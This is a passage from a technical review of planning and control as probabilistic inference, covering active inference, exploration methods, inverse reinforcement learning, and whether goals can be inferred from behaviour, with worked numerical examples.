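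The third test used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. Value belief propagation roughly matched the best of the other methods in the four domains that are almost deterministic. The other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, have randomness of about 0.2 on the same scale. There, value belief propagation clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, an approximate marginal MAP planner of a kind that came second in the 2018 competition.

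These results only partly support the theory. None of the six domains is as random as the synthetic problems in which value belief propagation beat every other method. Each competing method also combines a type of inference with its own approximation, so a better score could come from either the inference or the approximation. The comparison did not test speed either, since value belief propagation could run up to 150,000 rounds of messages before each move.

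Nuijten and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared the planning-entropy correction with ordinary belief propagation on three grid worlds with hidden features. On a frozen lake with unseen holes, the success rate was 54.5% with the correction and 51.9% without it, a difference within the margin of error. In a search for gold among hidden pits, the rates were 5.5% and 1.2%, and in the third world the two methods did equally well. The agents' main difficulty was a lack of information, which the planning entropy does not address. Researchers still use the correction, for example in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026).

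### Conditioning on success, maximising it, and maximising reward

Suppose the traveller has always chosen at random and has got home 63% of the time. If she now imitates her successful journeys, she gets home 79% of the time. If she maximised her probability of success, she would go to the station every day and always get home. Maximising expected reward might give a third answer. If getting home is worth 100, a train ticket costs 30 and a bus ticket costs 2, the train gives 70 and the bus stop gives 0.8 × 98 = 78.4 on average, so she should take the bus even though it sometimes fails to come.

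The two kinds of maximising agree if the chance of success is linear in reward, as in Cooper's method. Conditioning on success differs from both because it takes only one step from the old behaviour toward better behaviour. Russo calculates the size of that step.

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies the old probability of each action by Q/V, where Q is the chance of success after that action and V is the average chance in that state under the old policy. Russo's "action-influence" is the variance of Q divided by V². It equals the relative gain in the chance of success from using the new policy in that state alone. It also equals the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one, which is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² under the old policy.

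At the station, one turn always succeeds and the other always fails. The action-influence is 1, so conditioning doubles the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. For the choice of where to go, the chances of success under the old policy are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The action-influence is only 0.04, so conditioning changes that choice little. It makes her less likely to go to the station, because she ignored the board on past visits and succeeded only half the time.

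Russo proves that conditioning improves the old policy at least as much as any other change that is no larger in χ² divergence. Improvement here ignores the effect of actions on which states are visited, and the divergence gives more weight to states that are common on successful trajectories. The χ² limit is stricter than a KL limit about actions the old policy rarely took, but the new policy can easily drop actions under it.

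The step can be tiny. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. If a coin toss initially decides between them, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

Repeating the process helps because the traveller reads the board from the second round on. She starts to choose the station more often, and after ten rounds she goes there 82% of the time. Russo warns that progress can stall because nothing ensures that actions with very low probability still get tried. If we collect new attempts after every small training step, the method becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

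Some systems condition on a particular total reward instead of on success. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action in trajectories that earned a given total, and its user then asks for a high total. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a case where this fails even with unlimited data. One action always earns 1, while two others are gambles. A third of the trajectories that earned 1 took a gamble, so the model gambles a third of the time when conditioned on a reward of 1. The paper proposes conditioning on a quantity that does not depend on randomness in the environment, which in effect replaces the reward a trajectory earned with the expected reward.

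### A posterior over policies

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids the problem by putting the posterior over policies instead of trajectories. Each deterministic policy π gets a weight of exp(J(π)), where J(π) is its expected reward. Rewards are averaged over random outcomes before the exponential is applied, so a rare large reward affects the weight only through the average. The most probable policy is always one with the highest expected reward. The agent acts at random only because the posterior leaves some uncertainty about which policy to follow.

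For a single choice, the policy posterior gives the same probabilities as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The two differ when the same choice can come up again. In Tolpin's example, an agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or wait, which earns no reward and leads back to the same choice with probability 1/2. "Always stop" has weight e and "always wait" has weight 1, so the policy posterior stops with probability 0.73. The maximum-entropy policy stops with probability 0.55, because waiting gives it a chance to collect another entropy bonus.

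The most probable first action may still not belong to the best policy. If the traveller receives a reward of 1 for getting home, her best policy is to go to the station and follow the board, but the posterior probability of going to the station is 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the bus stop. The station's probability is reduced because the posterior also includes policies that go there and then ignore the board or do the opposite of what it shows. Using exp(J/0.1) instead raises it to 0.62. Unlike plain conditioning in the lottery, lowering the temperature here leads toward the right action.

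Approximation can also reintroduce the effect of luck, by favoring policies that happened to do well in simulation. Tolpin's algorithm compares ten simulated policies at a time by the rewards they earn. In one test, an agent started next to a swamp on slippery ground. When each simulated policy had its own random slips, the agent often took the shortest path to the goal, where it could slip into the swamp. When all the policies shared the same slips, the agent mostly moved out of reach of the swamp first.

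### When an agent treats its own action as evidence

The lottery error concerns events that come after an action. An agent can also draw false conclusions about facts settled before it acts, if it learned its model from people who knew more than it does.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An agent learns from many such demonstrations but isn't told where the prize is. It has seen the expert open each box half the time, so it picks one at random, say box 1. Whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was there. If the agent conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, although the true probability is still 1/2. It would then accept a bet that costs 0.8 and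 pays 1 if the prize is in the box, losing 0.3 on average.

The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation for causal models writes as do(a). Let θ be the location of the prize. Ordinary conditioning uses

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ).

The factor P(a | θ) is the evidence about θ that an informed person's choice provides. The agent chose without knowing θ, so its choice provides no evidence about θ, and P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2. The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box.

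To make this correction, the agent needs to know what causes what, which it cannot determine from probabilities alone. Suppose a magician secretly puts the prize in whichever box the player chooses. The demonstrations would look identical, but choosing box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, so the agent would be right to be certain the prize is there.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to agents that condition on reaching a goal. The agent chooses the goal itself, so the choice is not evidence that hidden facts favour the goal. A language model can make a similar error when it guesses a fact, writes the guess down and then continues as if an informed person had written it.

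The error disappears if the agent can see the hidden fact, and matters less if the agent's observations reveal most of that fact. The traveller who can read the board avoids the error because, once she knows the platform, she learns nothing more about the train from her own turn. Ortega and colleagues show that when the fact stays hidden, the correct way to imitate the expert is Thompson sampling. The agent draws a guess about the hidden fact from its current beliefs, acts as the expert would if the guess were true, and updates its beliefs only on what happens next.

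## Acting to reduce uncertainty: what conditioning on reward leaves out

Most of the agents discussed so far knew the odds and the rewards they faced. An agent that doesn't know them may benefit from trying an action with a low expected reward, because of what it will learn. Treating reward as evidence gives it no reason to do so.

### One unknown action

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) illustrates the problem with a repeated choice among N actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either always 2 or always −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1, say 0.999. Trying the second action once reveals its reward.

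Over L rounds, the safe action earns L. If the agent tries the unknown action first, it earns 2L in the good world. In the bad world, it earns 3 less in the first round than the safe action would, then switches to the safe action and finishes with L − 3. The average is 1.5L − 1.5, which is more than L if there are more than three rounds. With 100 rounds, the agent earns 148.5 on average instead of 100.

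Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew from the start which world it was in. The best strategy here has a regret of 0 in the good world and 3 in the bad one, or 1.5 on average.

In the version of control as inference that O'Donoghue and colleagues criticise, the agent replaces each unknown reward with its expected value, then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(expected reward/λ). The unknown action has an expected reward of 0. With ten actions and λ = 1, the agent picks it about once in 25 rounds. Lowering the temperature λ makes the agent take much longer to try it, and raising λ can at best make all ten actions equally likely. The entropy bonus makes the agent try different actions, but gives it no more reason to try the unknown action than one whose reward is certain to be 0.

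### Optimism about the world, not about luck

In principle, the agent could plan for how its beliefs will change by considering what it might observe and what it would do next. As O'Donoghue and colleagues point out, this is already an inference problem, and an agent that follows its solution explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so exact solutions are rarely practical.

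Thompson sampling is a simple approximation in which the agent draws a guess from its current beliefs and acts on it. In the good world, the agent takes the safe action once on average before trying the unknown one, for a regret of 1. In the bad world, it eventually tries the unknown action, for a regret of 3. Its average regret is therefore 2.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also propose a fix, K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. For each possible world, let Q be the expected reward from taking an action and then making the best later choices. K-learning weights the action by the average of exp(Q/λ) over the worlds the agent considers possible. At λ = 1, the unknown action gets a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76, compared with 2.72 for the safe one. The table shows how many rounds an agent with ten actions takes, on average, to first try the unknown one.

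| λ | Using expected rewards | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 1,331 | 1.1 |

The average of exponentials that caused the problem in the lottery is useful here. Q already averages over luck in the ordinary way, so the optimism applies only to what the agent doesn't know. This kind of optimism makes sense because a world that turns out to be good stays good, whereas a lucky draw may not happen again. The full algorithm gives each action a bonus inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried it, so the optimism fades as the agent learns.

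O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the true probability that each action is optimal and K-learning's choice probabilities. The divergence would be infinite if K-learning never chose an action that might be optimal, so the bound ensures that K-learning gives every such action some chance. The regret guarantee comes from the 2018 work and matches the best known guarantee for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors. In the example, K-learning's average regret is at most 2.2. The criticised method's regret grows in proportion to the number of actions, even at the best temperature.

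### Exploring over many steps

Exploration is harder when an agent must take a series of actions before it learns anything. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) gives the example of a chain of states with a final reward that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The agent can move right with a tiny penalty or leave the chain without one. It has to reach the end to find out what the reward is.

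At every state, the probability that moving right is optimal is 1/2. An agent that chooses each move independently with this probability completes a 20-decision chain about once in a million attempts. Its behaviour makes no sense in either world, since the best policy is either to leave immediately or to go all the way.

The remedy is to compute, at each state, the probability that an action is optimal given that the optimal policy would have reached that state. Once the agent has moved right, only the good world is consistent with that condition, so the agent continues to the end. On average, it gets there on its second attempt. Thompson sampling does equally well if the agent keeps the same sampled world throughout each attempt.

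The exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method called VAPOR. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a policy reaches state s and takes action a there. VAPOR chooses the policy that maximises

Σ d(s, a) [ r̄(s, a) + σ(s, a) √(−2 log d(s, a)) ],

where r̄ is the expected reward and σ measures the agent's uncertainty about it. The second term is a bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions. It disappears as the agent becomes certain, unlike an ordinary entropy bonus with a fixed temperature. In the chain example, VAPOR reaches the end on the first attempt.

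With S states, A actions and known dynamics, VAPOR's regret over T steps grows no faster than √(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the dynamics are also unknown, the bound is L√(SAT), where L is now the number of steps per attempt. The average loss per step therefore goes to zero as T grows. These bounds assume independent prior beliefs about the rewards and apply to regret averaged over worlds drawn from the agent's prior, so they don't guarantee low regret if that prior is badly wrong.

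Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version on 57 Atari games. It needed about half as much play as a similar agent to reach that agent's peak score, or two-thirds as much when that agent had an ordinary entropy bonus.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, a research programme led by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats action as inference, but gives the agent an explicit reason to seek information. It grew out of the free energy principle, which explains perception, learning and action in living things as ways of minimising variational free energy.

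To choose a plan π, an active inference agent minimises its expected free energy. Let s be the hidden state, o a future observation, and p̃(o) a distribution that gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. For one future step,

G(π) = −⟨log p̃(o)⟩ − I(s; o).

The first term represents the goal and, if p̃(o) is proportional to exp(r/λ), equals minus the expected reward divided by λ, plus a constant. The second term involves I(s; o), the mutual information between state and observation, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation.

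The same quantity can be split in another way. Mutual information is H(o) − H(o | s), so

G(π) = KL( q(o) ‖ p̃(o) ) + H(o | s),

where q(o) is what the agent predicts under the plan. The literature calls the first term risk and the second ambiguity, which is high when even a known state would give unpredictable observations. If the agent is also unsure of its model's parameters, it subtracts a third term, novelty, for what it expects to learn about them.

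In the repeated choice, trying the unknown action provides log 2, or 0.69, units of information. At λ = 1, G is −1 for the safe action and −0.69 for the unknown one, so the agent chooses the safe action. At λ = 2, the values are −0.5 and −0.69, so it tries the unknown one. The temperature λ sets how much reward a unit of information is worth. Because the calculation covers only one step, it gives the same answer whether the agent has two rounds left or two million, although the information is worth far more in the second case.

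### A likelihood or a prior

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the information term to how each scheme represents value. Control as inference adds an optimality variable to an otherwise unchanged model of the world, so value enters as a likelihood. Active inference instead changes the model's prior over observations to p̃(o), as if the agent expected to see what it prefers.

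To see the effect, score a plan by ⟨log q(s) − log p̃(s, o)⟩, where q(s) is the agent's prediction of the state. With value as a prior, p̃(s, o) = p(s | o) p̃(o), and the score becomes

⟨log q(s) − log p(s | o)⟩ − ⟨log p̃(o)⟩.

The first average compares the agent's belief before the observation with its belief afterwards. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, this average equals −I(s; o), and the score is G.

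When value is treated as a likelihood, the model's prediction of the state replaces p(s | o) and cancels q(s), leaving the expected reward, plus an entropy bonus if the agent chooses a policy. If the state is hidden, the objective also includes a penalty for unclear observations, but no reward for learning. Millidge and colleagues conclude that control as inference explores only at random, while active inference explores with a purpose. They see a disadvantage in how active inference builds preferences into the model of the world, which control as inference keeps separate from preferences.

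The schemes are most similar when the agent can observe the state. The ambiguity term is then zero, so G is a KL divergence from a preferred distribution, a case that Millidge and colleagues identify with KL control.

In their 2012 paper, Kappen, Gómez and Opper compared their theory with an earlier version of Friston's. In KL control, the divergence is an expected future cost, and minimising it gives a control that depends on time. Friston's free energy gave a control that leads to a fixed equilibrium distribution. They regarded this as the special case of KL control in which the horizon is infinite and neither the dynamics nor the costs change over time. Their comparison doesn't cover the information term, since neither theory as they described it had one.

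### Is the information term derived or added?

Defenders of active inference say information-seeking follows from the theory. In *From pixels to planning* (2024), expected free energy defines a prior over the paths an agent can control. The agent expects to follow paths with low expected free energy, and planning is inference under that prior.

But G differs from the ordinary variational free energy of the future. Future observations are as unknown as future states, so an ordinary free energy would include both and score a plan by ⟨log q(s, o) − log p̃(s, o)⟩. With the same model as above, this reduces to KL(q(o) ‖ p̃(o)), which is G without the ambiguity term. The term is useful in practice because without it the agent would value a coin toss as much as a clue, since both make its observations more varied. This is a good reason to add the term, but it doesn't show that the term follows from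 the ordinary free energy. Millidge and colleagues note that other objectives are also consistent with active inference.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* derives G from an ordinary free energy by changing the model instead. It multiplies the model by the agent's preferences and by three "epistemic priors", one of which favours states that give predictable observations. The logarithms of these priors add the missing terms, so the free energy equals the expected value of G plus a penalty for departing from the model's predictions.

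The proof works, but the paper explains that it constructs the priors to produce this result. The priors also depend on the posterior that the agent is trying to compute, so the agent couldn't have held them as beliefs beforehand. The same device could turn almost any cost into a free energy, since a prior proportional to exp(−cost) adds that cost to the free energy. Control as inference introduces reward in a similar way, so much the same criticism applies to it. Both schemes stipulate what the agent wants, and in active inference this includes information.

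Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, place this construction among the types of inference that differ only in their entropy terms. Write x for the state, u for the action, y for the observation and θ for the unknown parameters. They proved that the priors in the April 2025 version amount to adding

Σ [ H(y | x, θ) − H(x′ | x, u) ]

to the free energy of the original model. With the revised priors, Nuijten and colleagues obtained

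Σ [ 2H(y | x, θ) − H(y | x) − H(x′ | x, u) ],

which also rewards learning about θ. The correction changed because the priors did, which supports the view that the information term is a choice. They also showed that it doesn't replace the planning entropy, and that a complete active inference planner needs both.

### Does it help?

The information term greatly improved results in the three grid worlds where the planning entropy alone had done little. On the frozen lake, the success rate rose from 54.5% to 95.9%, and in the search for gold it rose from 5.5% to 40.7%. In the third world, an agent could check rocks from a distance before deciding whether to collect them. Agents using the full method earned 4.01 on average, while those using any other method walked straight to the exit and earned 1.

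*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* uses a maze to test whether an agent can act on what it learns. One of two locations is the goal, and a cue shows which. After visiting the cue, the agent restarts from a random place, so its next move must depend on where it is. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the other location, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit. The table gives averages over 200 attempts.

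| Method | Visited the cue | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 0.96 |
| Expected free energy of fixed action sequences | 66% | 0.56 |
| Conditioning on preferences | 0% | 0.33 |
| Planning entropy, no information term | 0% | 0.18 |

Sophisticated Inference, from Friston and others, searches a tree of possible future observations and responses. The third method assigns value to information but scores each action sequence as if the agent couldn't react to the cue, so the agent often takes the safe exit. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, conclude that an agent needs both a drive for information and plans that respond to events, but can make such plans without a tree search.

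These experiments don't show that an agent must value information for its own sake, because the methods without an information term also failed to anticipate how their beliefs would change. A planner that anticipated those changes would visit the cue or check the rocks for the sake of reward alone, as the best strategy does with the unknown action. The information term substitutes for that calculation and takes less computation. It is also unnecessary when the agent learns enough just by pursuing its goal. In another test, where an agent had to find a key and unlock a door, it succeeded 89% of the time with or without the term.

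### The exchange rate between information and reward

Active inference doesn't specify how much reward a unit of information is worth. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves that no fixed conversion rate between the two works in general. It compares active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose bonus reflects uncertainty about an action's value. Both agents have the same beliefs about transitions and group the world's states in the same way, so if both always choose the highest-scoring action, they differ only in the exploration bonus.

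The expected information from trying an action again shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of tries so far, but the typical error in the action's estimated value shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. After 10,000 tries, these are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants. If early bad luck makes the best action look slightly worse than another, and the information bonus is smaller than the error, the agent may abandon the best action and never discover its mistake. For any fixed exchange rate between information and reward, this happens with probability at least 1/24 in some problem with four states, two actions and two steps per episode.

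The usual active inference agent chooses at random, with better-scoring actions more likely, so it never abandons an action completely, but this also means it keeps choosing bad ones. A further problem is that part of its information term rewards unpredictable transitions even when the agent has nothing left to learn about them.

The paper fixes this by taking the square root of the information gain and multiplying it by the range of possible future values and a logarithmic factor. The table shows how regret grows over K episodes of H steps, or T = HK steps in total, ignoring logarithmic factors in the upper bounds. There are X groups of states and A actions, and one action can lead to at most Γ of the groups. The grouping is assumed to lose no relevant information.

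| Rewards | Agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Active inference or control as inference | At least proportional to K |
| Fixed | Calibrated active inference | At most H^(3/2) √(ΓXAT) |
| Fixed | Bayes-UCBVI | At most H^(3/2) √(XAT) |
| Chosen by an adversary | Calibrated active inference, uniform prior | At most H^(3/2) X √(AT) |
| Chosen by an adversary | Bayes-UCBVI | At least proportional to K/log K |

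The lower bounds hold only for some problems, so they are compatible with active inference's success in the mazes. With fixed rewards, the repaired agent's guarantee is still no better than that of an algorithm that counts visits. The repaired agent has an advantage when an adversary looks at the agent's data and chooses new goals that exploit its errors. Knowledge of the transitions helps with any goal, while Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is designed for one goal at a time. The agents in the last two rows also start from different priors, so the difference in their results may partly reflect those priors.

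Curiosity can also mislead an agent that has to learn how to group its raw observations into states. It may keep choosing a worse action because that action produces many different observations, even though the differences between them are unrelated to reward.

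## Whether goals can be read off behaviour

So far, this report has derived behaviour from a given cost. Someone watching an animal or a machine sees the behaviour and has to infer the goal, if there is one. In KL control, optimal behaviour is a posterior, but the formula for the posterior shows why something that behaves like one isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

### One walk, three explanations

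The optimal distribution p* is proportional to q exp(−R), so behaviour depends on the passive dynamics q and the cost R only through this product. We can move a factor from q to exp(−R), or the reverse, without changing the behaviour.

The two-step walker steps up with probability 3/4 from the start, 5/6 from +1 and 1/2 from −1. In the original problem, its uncontrolled steps were equally likely to go up or down, and ending anywhere but +2 cost ln 5. A second walker could have no costs and uncontrolled steps that already go up with probabilities 3/4, 5/6 and 1/2. Its best policy is to leave them unchanged, so it behaves exactly like the first walker without having a goal.

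The same behaviour can arise even when the walker is avoiding +2. Suppose its uncontrolled steps go up with probabilities 13/14, 25/26 and 1/2, and ending at +2 carries a penalty of ln 5. Under optimal control, the probabilities are again 3/4, 5/6 and 1/2. However many walks we watch, we can't tell whether the walker is seeking +2, avoiding it or indifferent to it.

### When we know the habits

The ambiguity shrinks if we can find out q separately, for instance by watching the system with its motors switched off. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal step gives

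log [ p*(x′ | x) / q(x′ | x) ] = −J(x′, t + 1) + c(x, t),

where c is the same for every next state x′. Comparing two possible next states therefore gives the difference in their cost-to-go. If we know that the walker's uncontrolled steps are even, its first step shows that −1 has a higher cost-to-go than +1 by log(0.75/0.25) = ln 3. The step from +1 shows that ending at 0 costs ln 5 more than ending at +2, and the step from −1 shows that 0 and −2 cost the same. These end costs already account for the whole difference of ln 3, so the walker has equal state costs at +1 and −1. We have recovered the original problem, up to constants that don't affect behaviour.

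Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse optimal control, or inverse reinforcement learning when the goals are expressed as rewards. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a method, published by Dvijotham and Todorov in 2010, that estimates the cost-to-go directly from observed transitions, without re-solving a control problem for every guess at the costs. *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (2016) starts from the same theory and approximates a continuous system with a finite set of states. When data are scarce, one can assume that the cost-to-go is a weighted sum of known features and find the weights that make the observed behaviour most likely, as in *On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (2023).

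According to the survey, a cost-to-go may not apply to a system with different dynamics. With the same end costs, the walker's cost-to-go at +1 would rise from 0.51 to 0.82 if uncontrolled steps went up only 30% of the time.

KL control has an advantage here over ordinary control because it definitely predicts that a system with no state costs follows q. In an ordinary problem with no costs, every policy is optimal, so *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) has to rule that case out by assumption.

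Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also fixes the habits, since its entropy bonus treats uniformly random action as the default. But if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, one environment still isn't enough. Given an observed policy π, we can choose any value function v we like and set

r(x, u) = λ log π(u | x) + v(x) − γ Σ p(x′ | x, u) v(x′),

where γ is the discount factor. The observed policy is then optimal for r. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this leaves one free number for every state.

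Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a second set of observations can remove this freedom. If the agent pursues the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, we can recover the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not different enough. Giving a bonus for entering certain states and taking it back on leaving them changes the reward but not the best policy. If such adjustments can turn the true reward into the same false one in both environments, the observations can't rule the false one out.

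Changing the environment can also tell the goal-seeking walker apart from the walker with habits. Suppose the ground slopes, which multiplies the odds of each uncontrolled step up by 3/7. After the first step, the two walkers still behave identically, going up with probability 0.68 from +1 and 0.30 from −1. But from the start, the goal-seeking walker goes up with probability 0.49 and the walker with habits with probability 0.56, because the goal-seeking walker's first step already allows for +2 being harder to reach later. The difference is small, so we would need to watch about 250 walks to favour the right description by odds of 20 to 1.

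This test works only if we know how the slope affects habits. Someone who favours the habit explanation could say that the slope changed the first step's habit by a different amount. Observation can distinguish the two descriptions only if we specify in advance what each predicts in the new environment.

Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, which *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists. The observer must see everything and be able to design new environments, and the agent must maximise a utility and generalise perfectly. Practical systems also rely on substantial assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer a simulated agent's desires, beliefs and goal from its path, and can check the answers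 against the agent's known mental states. The paper doesn't claim that behaviour alone would determine these mental states, and notes that questions about them are not well defined for an agent that lacks this structure.

### A goal for every policy

An agent's behaviour is consistent with even more goals when the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. *Math for AI safety* describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. An observer who sees only the behaviour could equally conclude that the drone has an accurate map and the goal of blocking the road.

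McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study what happens when the observer can choose the beliefs and the goal together. Their work is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, an observer may adopt the stance toward any system, whatever is inside it.

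They describe a system only by its policy, meaning the probability of each output given everything that has happened so far. The observer then imagines an environment that responds to those outputs and sometimes emits a success signal, which the system can't see. If no other policy is more likely to achieve success at least once, the observer may say the system believes it is in that environment and wants success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

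Every policy can be read this way. In an environment where success is impossible, for example, all policies do equally badly, so all of them are optimal. We might exclude such cases by requiring an environment in which the policy is *uniquely* optimal, so that the goal predicts the behaviour. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that such an environment exists for a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

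One half of the proof concerns random policies. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only best policy.

For the other half, given any deterministic policy, we can build an environment to test it. At each step, the system succeeds with probability 3/4 if it has so far done exactly what the policy would do. Once it departs from the policy, it can no longer succeed. The policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while every other policy has some chance of departing before it succeeds.

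We can attribute to a clock a goal that uniquely explains its behaviour by saying it believes that it must tick exactly as it does or lose everything. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an explanation would rarely, if ever, be useful, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another. The framework does show that being optimal for some goal does not distinguish one behaviour from another.

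The result about random policies depends on how we define a goal. A mixture of policies has the average of its components' success probabilities, but its KL cost is lower than the average of their KL costs. The walker's random policy is therefore uniquely optimal in its KL control problem. This still doesn't give us a better test for goals, because any policy is uniquely optimal if we take it as the passive dynamics and set the state costs to zero.

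Limited memory can also make a random policy the only optimal one. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a driver has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but can't remember having passed any. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), so p = 1/2 is the only optimal choice without memory.

### Acting as if success has not come yet

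If we attribute beliefs to a system, we would like them to change sensibly as it acts and observes. McGregor and colleagues find that the attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule, but at each step the system must also update as if it had just failed. They call this value-laden filtering. The system can't see the success signal and may well have succeeded, so the failure, like the "yes" answers in control as inference, is treated as evidence even though nobody has observed it.

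One example has two environments, X and Y. In the first step, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters X; otherwise it fails and enters Y. It can't tell which has happened. In X, action A brings a second success, while in Y the agent needs action B to succeed at all.

The goal is to succeed at least once, and an agent in X has already done so. Choosing B therefore guarantees success, in either the first step or the second, whereas choosing A gives a 0.9 chance. So the best agent chooses B, as if it were certainly in Y, even though ordinary updating gives X a probability of 0.9, which seems to favour A.

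We can also describe the same agent by changing the imagined environment so that only the first success counts, which leaves every policy's chance of success unchanged. The agent can then believe, correctly, that it is probably in X, and choose B because it has nothing left to gain in X. Both descriptions predict the same actions, even though the first gives the agent a belief that is wrong nine times out of ten.

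### Reading noise as control

In a posterior over trajectories, the noise looks as if it were steering. The physicist De Giuli (2025), in *Noise equals control*, takes this appearance literally. He studies systems that noise occasionally carries from one stable state to another, such as networks of chemical reactions in a cell. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In control theory, the agent is whatever selects the control, and a system shows goal-directed behaviour if a non-zero control achieves an objective.
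2. Noise enters the equations of motion in the same place as a control.
3. When the noise is weak, a rare transition usually follows the path that needs the least total squared noise, which is also the path that optimal control would take between the same two states.
4. Noise therefore acts as a control whose objective is to reach the final state, so we are justified in describing the system as an agent.

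The mathematics is sound, and De Giuli works it out for a particle in a double well. The landscape has height −x²/2 + x⁴/4, with valleys at −1 and +1 and a hill between them at 0. Without noise, the particle moves with velocity x − x³ and settles in a valley. To move it slowly from −1 to +1 with the least effort, a controller should push with force 2(x³ − x) until it reaches the top, then stop pushing. At −0.5, for example, the controller pushes with force 0.75 and the landscape pulls back with 0.375, so the particle climbs with velocity 0.375. It would slide down from the same point at the same speed, so the climb is the slide in reverse.

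In De Giuli's system, noise is what pushes the particle. If the noise has a variance of 1/5 per unit of time, the particle crosses after about 54 units on average. If the variance is 1/12, the average is about 1,800 units. De Giuli says that transitions that need more control happen less often, so the average wait for them is longer.

But all of this describes only the crossings that succeed. With a variance of 1/12, only 1.5% of the particles that get as far as −0.5 go on to reach +1 before falling back to −1. The noise at −0.5 pushes these particles toward +1 with an average force of 0.74, very close to the optimal 0.75, but the average push across all particles that get to −0.5 is zero. The noise appears to steer particles toward +1 because we selected the ones that arrived there.

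Saying that the particle was aiming for +1 also implies something about what would have happened under different conditions. If we knocked the particle back during its climb, a controller aiming for +1 would start pushing again. The noise in this example has the same distribution wherever the particle is, so it would not compensate for the setback. De Giuli's definition also applies to the particles that climbed to −0.5 and fell back. Noise carried them to −0.5 along much the same path that a controller would have used to take them there, so they would count as having pursued −0.5. Because the definition lets us pick the goal after seeing where the particle went, it can't show that the particle was aiming there.

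De Giuli's most suggestive example is a double well that rocks slowly, so that each valley's barrier rises and falls. Crossings tend to happen when the barrier is lowest, and he describes the system as choosing the best time to cross. But with his numbers and a variance of 1/12, the main factor in the crossing rate is about 120 times larger at the lowest barrier than at the highest, so noise of constant strength would produce the same pattern.

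De Giuli also let random noise set the thrust of a simulated rocket. The best of 1,000 flights reached a height of 1.39, compared with 1.58 for the optimal thrust. The goal in that experiment was De Giuli's, and he pursued it by picking out the best flight.

De Giuli concedes that the noise is not free in the way a control normally is, that nobody can predict exactly when a crossing will occur, and that the system appears goal-directed only while it is crossing. His mapping is still useful for calculating how rare events happen, but it justifies calling the system an agent only in the sense he defines.

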